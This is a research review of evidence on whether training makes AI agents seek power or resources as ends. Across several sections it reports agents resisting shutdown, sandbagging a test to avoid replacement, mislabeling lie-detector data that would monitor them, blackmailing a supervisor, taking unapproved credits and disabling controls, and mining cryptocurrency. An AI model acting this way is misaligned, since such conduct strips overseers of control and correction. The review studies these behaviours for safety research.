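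Animals show the same pattern. Bouton, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that when a response stops producing a reward, animals learn to withhold it in that context but do not unlearn it, so it can return when the context changes. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes a similar effect for punishment, in which reward-seeking punished in one setting reappears in the setting where the animal first learned it.

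Developers can use *inoculation prompting* to try to keep an unwanted behavior from generalizing. They train the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the behavior, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works because the instruction already makes the behavior likely, so the model is under less pressure to learn it in general. But *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that when researchers used an invented word as the cue, ordinary English synonyms often brought out the behavior as well.

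#### A test with limits on resources

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied a case closer to the office agent. Shen used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on jobs where it could get more done by sending more requests to an outside service. Some jobs set a strict limit on requests, which the model could break to score higher, while others allowed more requests. Heavy use therefore earned reward in both kinds of job.

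When a quarter of the training jobs had a strict limit, the model broke it for profit in 18.8% of restricted test jobs. After the same amount of training on restricted jobs alone, the figure was 81.3%. If the model had used a single shared weight for both kinds of job, the habit of heavy use would have spread from the permitted jobs to the restricted ones, but at this stage it mostly had not. With further training, however, the model trained on the mix broke the limits in 97.9% of restricted tests. The wider mix therefore affected how fast the model learned to break the limits, but did not keep the final rate low.

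Shen also trained models with a penalty for every violation. In one comparison, the model trained with the penalty never broke the limit for profit in 48 attempts, while the model trained without it did so in 70.8% of its attempts. The penalized model still used extra requests when it had permission. Some of this restraint carried over to new kinds of work. When models trained only on repairing and certifying software had to allocate resources instead, the one trained with the penalty broke the limits for profit in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the one trained without it.

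In the toy model, restraint can spread only by weakening the drive. Shen's network may instead have learned a feature that different contexts share, such as attention to stated limits, while remaining willing to use resources when allowed. This is encouraging for people who expect learned values to restrain a drive, but with violations in more than a quarter of attempts, the restraint was far from reliable. The experiment measured only behavior, and the network may have sought the extra requests only as a means to finish more work.

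### Exploration and planning

A strong drive can make its own exceptions harder to learn, because training compares only the actions that the agent tries. The toy model leaves this out by assuming that every context reaches its target. Suppose an agent whose drive has a weight of 4.0 meets a new kind of job that penalizes seeking resources. It seeks them 98% of the time, so it rarely tries holding back, which would score better. In 86% of groups of eight attempts, it would seek resources all eight times, leaving GRPO no restrained attempt to compare them with. If the company adds penalized jobs only late in training, the agent may learn very little from them.

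The toy model also treats every weight as a push toward one action, which describes a habit better than a plan. An agent that plans compares the likely outcomes of several actions, and reward strengthens that comparison too. Comparing outcomes helps in all hundred kinds of job, including the twenty where spare money is useless, so by the arithmetic that favored the common value, planning should gain more weight than a habit of saving money. But this doesn't determine whether the agent will plan for finished jobs, high scores or money, which often go together in the eighty kinds of job where money helps.

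## What the behaviour of current AI agents shows

Turner's 2024 argument led to the prediction that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power without any larger plan. Turner admitted that these predictions are vague but applied them to systems built within three years, two of which have now passed, so that nobody could keep defending the hypothesis by saying it "just hasn't happened yet".

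Gwern thought in 2024 that both predictions had already come true and that ordinary instrumental drives explained them. Evidence for Turner would therefore have to show why agents seek power, as well as that they do. An agent that blocks its own shutdown may have a final goal of staying on, may need to stay on to finish its task, may be imitating the many stories in which an AI fights to survive, or may have been given unclear instructions.

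Experimenters can partly separate these four explanations. Clearer instructions should stop behaviour that came from confusion. Behaviour that served the task should stop once it no longer helps, and imitation should be rarer in settings that don't resemble a story. A final drive could persist through all of these changes, although a clear instruction might still outweigh it.

### Steering models toward power

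Researchers can steer a language model without retraining it by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal activity while it answers. They find the vector by comparing the network's activity on prompts that bring out a trait with its activity on prompts that bring out the opposite. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested this method on 50 traits in Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, and compared it with telling the model to play the part. Power-seeking was among the traits that gained most from steering, along with sycophancy and hallucination (making things up).

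This fits Turner's first prediction only loosely. The ranking measures how far steering beats prompting, so a trait can rank high because prompting works badly. That may well happen with power-seeking if a model has learned to avoid harmful roles. A large gain is also weak evidence of a drive, since hallucination gained more than 60 points on a 100-point scale and the model presumably doesn't want to make things up. In absolute terms, steering worked better for personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 points on average) than for the group of undesirable traits that includes power-seeking (71.3). Steering also roughly halved the answers' relevance to the question. And the model only answered questions, whereas Turner's prediction is about agents.

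*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steers a model that can ask the user questions, search the web, run code or handle files. The five steering vectors targeted different traits, but each mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user, and it never ran code. With the autonomy vector, questions fell to 5% of calls, and calls that ran code rose to 48%. Even the vector meant for deference cut questions to 16%.

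This model was thus easier to push toward acting alone than toward any more specific change. But an agent that stops asking questions may just be doing its work. All five traits also concern how an agent works, so the experiment doesn't compare autonomy with goals such as honesty or concern for customers.

Prompts can also make a model more or less likely to propose instrumentally useful actions. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, in which a model can propose actions such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. With a short addition to the prompt that stressed finishing the task without interruption, Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed such actions in 81.7% of scenarios. With an addition that demanded openness and obedience to human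 overrides, the rate was 2.8%.

The gap between the two prompts was 79 percentage points for this model but only 35 for the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so most of the effect looks like instruction-following. Hoscilowicz compared only the two additions and didn't try to steer the models toward any other goal, so the results don't show which direction was easier. None of these studies tests Turner's first prediction, which would require equal effort to steer an agent toward power and toward several ordinary goals.

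### Power-seeking without a larger plan

The incident that best fits Turner's second prediction happened during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with tools. The developers learned from security alarms, not from the training statistics, that the agent was using their processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of its prompts contained instructions to do this, and the mining took computing power away from training.

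The developers call behavior like this cryptocurrency mining an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning. But mining has no obvious use in most tasks, so it isn't clear what goal it would have served. A drive for money as an end in itself could explain it, but so could imitation, since the internet contains many accounts of people hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency. One incident without a comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

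Reinforcement can also spread a habit to actions that achieve nothing. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that earned a small reward for each message they sent. One agent began to send duplicate messages, but it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. If a rewarded habit of gathering money spread in the same way, an agent might gather things it has no use for. This would look like power-seeking without a plan, though it could be what Ngo calls a heuristic rather than a goal.

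#### Seven office tasks with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a more systematic study, gave agents jobs much like those of the hypothetical office agent. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts include using an account with higher priority and disabling the controls that are about to end a training run. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it in the files and tools available.

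Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, which differ in ways that bear on the four explanations:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on how often agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Blocked the official procedure | Up 15.7 percentage points |
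| Allowed the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| Made the rule against it vague | Up 4.8 points |
| Called success critical | No change |
| Added language about the agent's existence to the critical version | Down 0.5 points |
| Made an allowed shortcut useless | Down 7.6 points |

In the last and most informative comparison, agents took an allowed shortcut in about 8% of runs when it was useful and about 0.5% when it was useless. An agent that wanted credits or access for their own sake could have used the shortcut to get them even when it didn't help with the task, but the agents almost never did. They also took the shortcut more often when the official procedure was blocked, which suggests that they wanted it as a means to the task.

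Imitation explains little of this behaviour, since dramatic language made no difference. A vague rule did make shortcuts more common, so unclear instructions are part of the explanation. But in 69 of the 83 cases confirmed by closer review, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before taking the shortcut, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. In one run where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

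*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) also suggests that agents overreach to complete their task. In a small pilot study, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in four environments with obstacles such as limits on how many requests it could send. Reviewers found at least one overreaching action of medium or high severity in 53 of 80 runs. Turning on a mode that makes the agent persist in its goal raised the number of such actions from 39 to 52. The agent didn't tell the user about roughly a third of them.

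Turner was therefore right that agents would overstep their limits without a larger plan. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. But the agents in their tasks mostly overstepped to get the job done, which is the explanation Gwern preferred. Their tests could still have missed a weak drive. Turner gives the example of an agent that buys slightly more computing power than it needs. A test that counts only shortcuts would miss this if the agent followed the official procedure.

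### Why models resist shutdown

The best-known tests of self-preservation come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their design. Thirteen models had to solve a list of math problems, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

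An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to comply even if this kept it from finishing its work. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models resisted shutdown only because it was unclear which instruction took priority. The team told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that shutdown came first and that they could comply by continuing to request problems. Thorstad reports that resistance then fell to zero. It stayed at zero when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a more capable one. In another version, the shutdown order came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always obeyed.

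Unfinished work and unclear instructions together explain these results well, though the two are hard to separate because the instructions were unclear about whether to finish the work. This explanation doesn't require a final drive to stay on, but the experiments don't exclude one. A model might want to keep running and still obey a clear order because it cares more about obeying. The results do show that any such drive in these models was too weak to override a clear order. Grok 4 is a partial exception, since it needed an unusually forceful instruction.

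The wording of the task matters in other settings too. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. They also found that companies hardly ever include that emphasis in real prompts.

Some models have interfered with shutdowns even when they weren't pushed to complete a task. Dawn Song, whose team studied how models treat one another, told Fortune that the team's prompts didn't emphasize task completion. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a positive history. In a separate Fortune (2026) article, Song's team suggested that human writing may have given models an urge to protect others. The models would then be imitating human loyalty rather than stories about evil machines. An urge to protect others is also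 different from a drive for the model's own survival.

### Giving up computing power

Shutdown may not be what agents resist most. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, report its own mistake, hand its work over to a replacement or give up some of its access. The study counted as self-preservation any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It checked the agent's actions as well as its words, because in 35% of the self-preservation cases the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

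Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the kinds of decision tested, requests to give up access or computing power produced the highest rate, 69%, and ranked first or tied for first in 13 of the 15 models. Decisions about whether to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

Agents would do this if they had a drive for resources, but also if they needed the resources for their work. In self-preservation cases, agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the researchers could change the reasons separately. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, episodes in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of the total, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work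 was less likely to fail without the agent, mentions of the task roughly halved and mentions of its own fate did not change.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that required the same decision but differed in who would bear the cost:

- When doing well on a short knowledge test meant that the agent would be replaced and deleted, it deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes. Without that threat, the figure was 5%.
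- An agent labeling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabeled deceptive ones in 21% of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another AI or a human employee.
- An agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes.
- Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove the agent, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool.

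The knowledge test is the best evidence here for a drive that doesn't serve the task, because giving wrong answers doesn't help complete the test. It doesn't prove that the drive is final, since the agent might expect to be more useful to people than its replacement, or might be acting out a familiar plot in which an AI hides its abilities to survive. Two of the three models with readable reasoning classed almost every episode as a test but still showed self-preservation.

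The clinic and cost-cutting cases are evidence against the view that instrumental drives come to dominate. Most agents gave up their own memory when nobody else depended on it, and they defended an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Concern for other people or for the work, which Turner's critics would call a context-bound value, affected these decisions more than concern for the agent's own survival did. But in these cases, concern for people or the work also led agents to resist their instructions.

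A role-reversal test may have picked up something like Turner's weak drive. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model compares an AI already in use with a possible replacement twice, playing a different one each time but seeing the same performance figures. The model shows bias if it recommends keeping the current system when playing that system but recommends replacing it when playing the replacement. This happened most when the systems' performance differed by less than 2%, which is where a slight preference for oneself would be most visible. But a model that argues for whichever side it is given would produce the same reversals, even if it had no interest in surviving.

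### Stories about AI

Imitation is a particularly plausible explanation for the most dramatic results. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails and learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Anthropic later concluded that the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

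Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. This makes it unlikely that the model was knowingly playing a part for its testers, but a model can still reproduce a pattern from its training text without recognizing it as a story.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, also points out that harmful action was the only option in the scenario that preserved the model's goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. Models sometimes argued that they were valuable to the company, which would make survival a means of serving the company. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the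 scenarios trigger.

If Anthropic is right about the source, the blackmail is weak evidence about whether drives grow through reward. A model could learn from stories to value its own survival, even as a final goal, without ever being rewarded for surviving. Gulf News also reports that, according to Anthropic, newer models no longer show the behavior. However, Anthropic describes related problems in later case studies, in which agents altered records, mislabeled a transcript or steered a human coworker against the user's instructions. With the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

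### Models before and after reinforcement learning

All of these experiments test finished models, so they can't show whether reward created the behaviour. When He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, they asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more than other models do. Comparing different models can't fully answer this, because the models usually differ in other ways too.

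*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then to prefer better answers over worse ones. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer is correct.

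| Stage of training | Answers that showed instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 11.8% |

The rate then fell to less than half of what it was before reinforcement learning began. It should have kept rising if rewarding success were enough to build up a drive for power. A larger version of the model also declined overall, starting at 35.5% and ending at 22.4%. The rise in the middle is less certain than the later fall, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version. The wording of the scenarios doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since removing the effect of harmful-sounding prompts from the scores left the overall decline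 unchanged.

This is evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning strengthens instrumental drives, but only weak evidence against Ngo and Turner, whose arguments require tasks in which resources or power help. A model can't solve an equation by acquiring money or renting a machine, so this kind of training would rarely have rewarded it for trying. The evidence is also limited because InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes about a scenario, and a model that no longer writes about avoiding shutdown may still take extra computing power when it has tools.

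Training that rewards resource-seeking is rare in the published research. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a paper on how training on human feedback can amplify unwanted biases, counts "resource acquisition" as one of them, but defines it as asking the user for more information, data or resources to improve the conversation. That is closer to good service than to a drive for power. Shen's experiment with request limits rewarded heavy use of a resource, but the extra requests always helped the model get more work done. ROME's developers caught their agent mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, but its tasks were not designed to reward gathering resources. No published study appears to have trained an agent on many tasks that reward gathering resources and then checked whether it had become more eager to gather them when they were useless.

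## Experiments on means that became ends, and the one still missing

Small game-playing networks, pigeons, rats and chimpanzees have all learned to pursue things that helped them get something else, and researchers have observed what happened when those things stopped helping. Few of these experiments also measured what the learner would give up for something that no longer helped, and whether a drive dominates depends on that.

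### Keys with no chests left to open

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a maze game with keys and chests. The agent collects a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, all with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could therefore open a chest, and the supply of keys limited the reward the agent could earn.

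The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so that half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. The paper gives no rate for either behavior. Its learning curve shows much lower reward in the new mazes than in training, but the two kinds of maze may not offer the same amount of reward.

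In most of these games, the means persisted as a goal without overriding the end. Collecting spare keys delayed opening a chest, but training discounted later reward by just 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour would make a chest worth only about 5% less. The means did override the end when the agent chased the keys in its inventory and gave up chests it could have opened.

It is less clear that the agent wanted keys for their own sake. It never met a surplus key in training, so it could not have learned there that keys could be useless, and it may just have followed what Ngo calls a heuristic of going to any key in sight. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because they gave it more frequent feedback than chests did. Useless keys can also attract an agent that was never rewarded for collecting them in the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation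 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a maze with a key but no door, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

#### How many surplus keys correct the habit

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports experiments on a rebuilt version of the game, in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under ordinary training, agents put too much effort into collecting keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests. Some other mistaken goals were easier to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels largely fixed this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a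 repeat of that experiment in which an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level.

A proof in the 2025 paper explains why a few counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose training stops improving an agent once its average score is within 2% of the best possible. If only 1% of the mazes have surplus keys, an agent that always collects every key loses at most 1% of the average score, so training may not correct it. The paper also tests methods that pick out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These usually corrected mistaken goals with fewer counterexamples. In the keys game, though, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results.

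Spare money is useless to the office agent in 20% of job types, more than the 10% that corrected the key collectors. But collecting a surplus key wasted the mouse's time, while unspent money may not lower the office agent's score.

An agent that overvalues a means can do much worse than act inefficiently. Marklund and colleagues construct a simple environment in which an agent whose reward treats someone's means as ends produces outcomes that the person would strongly reject. The mistake there is in the reward function, whereas the key collector developed its habit under a correct one.

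### Two pulls in one maze network

Kokotajlo's main example of a proxy, the network that went past the cheese toward the corner of the maze, also comes from Langosco and colleagues. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied the network in more detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the path forks, with the cheese one way and the top right corner the other. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither goal always determined where it went.

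Which goal the network pursued depended on the maze. Using three distances, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the network more strongly, even when it took the same number of steps to reach. Seeing cheese nearby seems to have activated the pull toward it, much as being near a bag of pretzels activates the desire for them in Turner's example.

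The team also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked where the cheese was. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze with cheese somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a chosen place by raising a single number out of 32,768, though this worked less well the further that place was from the route to the top right corner. Turner later made a similar prediction about steering agents toward power.

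These results support the idea that a trained network can have context-bound goals and that such goals can win most conflicts with a more general one. They don't show that a narrow goal can beat a broad one that was reinforced more often, because the cheese was in the top right area in every training maze, so training reinforced the pulls toward the corner and the cheese equally often. The corner was also never a means in the way that a key is a means of opening a chest, because going there doesn't help the network get cheese that is somewhere else.

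Results from a single network also call for caution. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color instead of shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing only the random seed, which sets the chance events in training, could make the agent prefer shape instead.

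### Values that survive a second round of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to varying how often training reinforces a value. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal, such as a red diamond. The other 96 first learned one goal and then trained for just as long on a second, which could share the first goal's color or shape. Brown and Young tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of pairs.

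Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained to pursue red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more and crosses less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

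Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal reaches a target value. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's two features gains

(T − v) / 2

where T is the target and v is the value the agent already gives to the goal. Take a target of 4. After training on red diamonds, red and diamond each have a weight of 2. A red cross then already has a value of 2, so training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to cross. Red ends up at 3 and cross at only 1. Without the first stage, each would have reached 2.

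The model can be extended to a third stage, which the experiment did not include. If that stage rewards red rings, the weight on red rises to 3.5 and the weight on ring reaches only 0.5. Red then outweighs any single shape, and its weight equals the sum of the three shape weights, as the shared weight does in the earlier toy model. A drive for resources could grow in the same way if it were useful in successive stages of training, leaving less for each new value to explain.

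This is the best available evidence that repeated reinforcement strengthens a value at the expense of others. It does not directly test the claim about power, because no color or shape in these mazes helps the agent get anything, so none is a means. The experiment had at most two stages and used one random seed for each sequence of goals. Ease of learning mattered as well as repetition. Shapes usually influenced the agents more than colors did, and black, also the color of the walls, had the least influence.

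The results also bear on Turner's hope that a value learned early will have "job security". When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change what the agent valued. But across all the agents, including another 190 trained with distracting objects, a model that left out the order predicted choices almost as well as the full model, with an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151. A model that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204. Early training therefore had a lasting effect, but the order of the stages usually made little difference.

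### Tokens that buy food and water

In 1936 John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for tokens they could exchange for food, and that they preferred these to tokens they couldn't exchange. Timothy Hackenberg's 2009 review of later work treats tokens as conditioned reinforcers, things that reward an animal because of what they have led to. On this account, the chimpanzees wanted the tokens as a means to food.

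The behaviorist B. F. Skinner made an early version of the argument from breadth in 1953. He proposed that a reinforcer linked to several rewards, such as money, should be more effective than one linked to a single reward, because the animal will usually want at least one of them. Few animal experiments bear on this, because nearly all the work with animals used tokens linked to one reward (DeFulio et al., 2014).

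DeFulio's team gave pigeons green tokens for food, red tokens for water and white tokens for either. When food tokens took few pecks to earn, hungry pigeons earned about as many of them as of the white ones. As food tokens required more pecks, the pigeons switched to white tokens and exchanged them almost entirely for food. In *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) tested six pigeons over a much wider range of requirements, up to 1,500 pecks for a token. Demand was highest for food tokens and lowest for water tokens, with white tokens in between even though they could be exchanged for either. The pigeons showed the same order of preference when they chose between two kinds of token directly.

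*The Effects of Token Menu Manipulations on Token Demand* (Regnier, 2021) found a result closer to Skinner's prediction. Demand for tokens was highest when they could buy any of 12 items of mixed kinds, and lowest when they could buy only three basic rewards. But a token that buys more things is more useful, so higher demand for it doesn't show that anyone wants tokens for their own sake.

To find that out, an experimenter has to take away the reason for earning the tokens. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes behavioral research, Andrade and Hackenberg did this with pigeons in 2017. Once food and water were freely available outside the sessions, the pigeons earned far fewer tokens but did not stop completely. Continuing to earn them required the pigeons to give up little except some effort.

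A means with many uses is also harder to devalue. In a 2018 study that Behaviorist Book Club also covers, two children with developmental conditions worked for snacks or tokens, and each reward took more work than the last. Eating snacks beforehand made the children less willing to work for snacks but not for tokens, and they then chose to work for leisure activities instead of food. Someone who saw only the unchanged effort for tokens might conclude that the children valued tokens in themselves. A devaluation test for money or computing power therefore has to remove every use the agent might have for it.

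#### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a classic devaluation test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the two kinds unappealing by pairing it with illness. When the rats could later press the lever but received no food, they pressed less if the pellets they had worked for were the ones paired with illness. Pressing itself had never made them ill, so they had evidently been pressing to get that food.

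Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever after the same treatment. Psychologists usually call this a habit, although it looks like terminalization. The sight of the lever triggers the press, and the rat doesn't consider what will follow. A rat that wanted to press for its own sake should work to reach a lever in an unfamiliar place, but a rat with only a habit would have no reason to. The key collector might have had either a habit or a desire for keys. The difference matters for dominance because a habit can waste time wherever its trigger appears, but only a goal leads an agent to plan and overcome obstacles.

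### Misers and careful workers

People seem to provide stronger cases. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money is at first desirable only for what it buys, but that many people come to want having it more than using it. Their desire for money can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought that power and fame attract people so strongly mainly because they help fulfill so many other wishes. This is close to Ngo's argument, including the idea that a drive's strength depends on how many other goals it serves.

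Mill's purpose, however, was to explain virtue. People may first value honesty because it brings trust and other benefits, and then come to love it for its own sake. If Mill is right, the process that makes a miser also produces people who won't lie for money. This process favors power over the values that could restrain it only to the extent that power is useful more often.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the process its usual name, functional autonomy. He argued that adult motives become independent of the needs they grew out of. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea, although sailing began as a way to earn a living; a worker who insists on doing a careful job when neither security nor praise depends on it any longer; and a miser who keeps adding to a useless pile of money. Most of these motives are tied to a particular trade or place, so the examples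 include context-bound values as well as a broadly useful drive.

Among these cases, only the miser clearly suggests dominance. Skinner wrote that a miser may starve rather than part with money. If so, a means has overridden the most basic end it served. But misers are unusual, and they may hoard because they fear future poverty, in which case money is still a means. Almost everyone learns that money is useful in nearly every part of life, yet most people still spend it on children, friends and holidays. If breadth of reinforcement were enough to make a drive dominant, misers should be much more common.

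### Drives that evolution supplied

Human examples have a further problem because people did not learn all of their drives during their own lives. Babies want food without first learning that it helps them survive. Evolution built hunger into the brain's reward system, so food is an end for each person from the start, even though eating helped our ancestors reproduce.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this process with simulated agents in 2010. They separated fitness, the standard for judging an agent's whole life, from the reward function it learned from, and searched for reward functions that led to high fitness. Langosco and colleagues note that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better by the true standard when they learn from a proxy for it. In one of the simulations, fitness counted only the food an agent ate, but the boxes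 in its world held no food for the first half of its life. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, because an agent that had already learned to open them could eat as soon as food appeared.

Such an agent has an intrinsic drive to open boxes because the search put it into the reward function, not because the drive began as a means during the agent's life. The human wish for prestige, which Ngo and colleagues compare to an AI's drive for resources, may have a similar origin. If so, it shows that selection over many generations can produce a drive for something broadly useful, but it is little evidence on whether learning can turn a means into an end. Money is a better example because it is too recent for people to have evolved a specific desire for it, though some of its attraction may come from an evolved interest in status.

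It is debatable which half of this comparison applies to AI. Reinforcement learning resembles a lifetime of learning in that rewards adjust one agent's behavior step by step. It also resembles evolution in that it shapes a network that may do its own learning while it runs. On the second view, training could write a drive for resources directly into the network, without the agent first working out that resources are useful. Singh and colleagues' results would then be more relevant than those from the pigeon experiments.

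### An experiment that would separate the positions

No published experiment appears to vary how many kinds of task reward a drive and then compare the drive's strength with that of the agent's other values. Brown and Young varied how often a feature of the goal recurred, but none of those features was a means to the goal. Regnier varied how many things a token could buy, but measured only demand for the token. The key collector learned to pursue a real means, but only in one kind of task. A new experiment could combine the useful parts of all three.

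The missing experiment would need ten families of simulated office jobs. In every job the agent can gather credits, and in some jobs it can use them at a shop to buy tools that raise its chance of success. One group of agents finds the shop open in two families, a second group in five and a third in all ten. A control group never finds it open.

Every agent could do 50,000 jobs, 5,000 in each family, with the shop open in exactly 10,000 of them. The shop would be open for all 5,000 jobs in each of two families for the first group, 2,000 jobs in each of five for the second, and 1,000 jobs in each of ten for the third. Fixing the total separates breadth from practice, because an agent that can use credits in ten families would otherwise also receive far more rewards for gathering them. All three groups would also do 40,000 jobs in which credits are useless, whereas the key collector had never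 seen a surplus key.

Training should not penalize gathering credits while the shop is closed. Otherwise the 40,000 jobs with a closed shop could remove the habit in every group, as surplus keys did once they appeared in 10% of the mazes. A second version could add a small penalty to test how much correction the drive survives. A third could leave the shop open in 1,000 jobs per family for every group, so that breadth and the number of rewards rise together, as they usually would in a real company's training.

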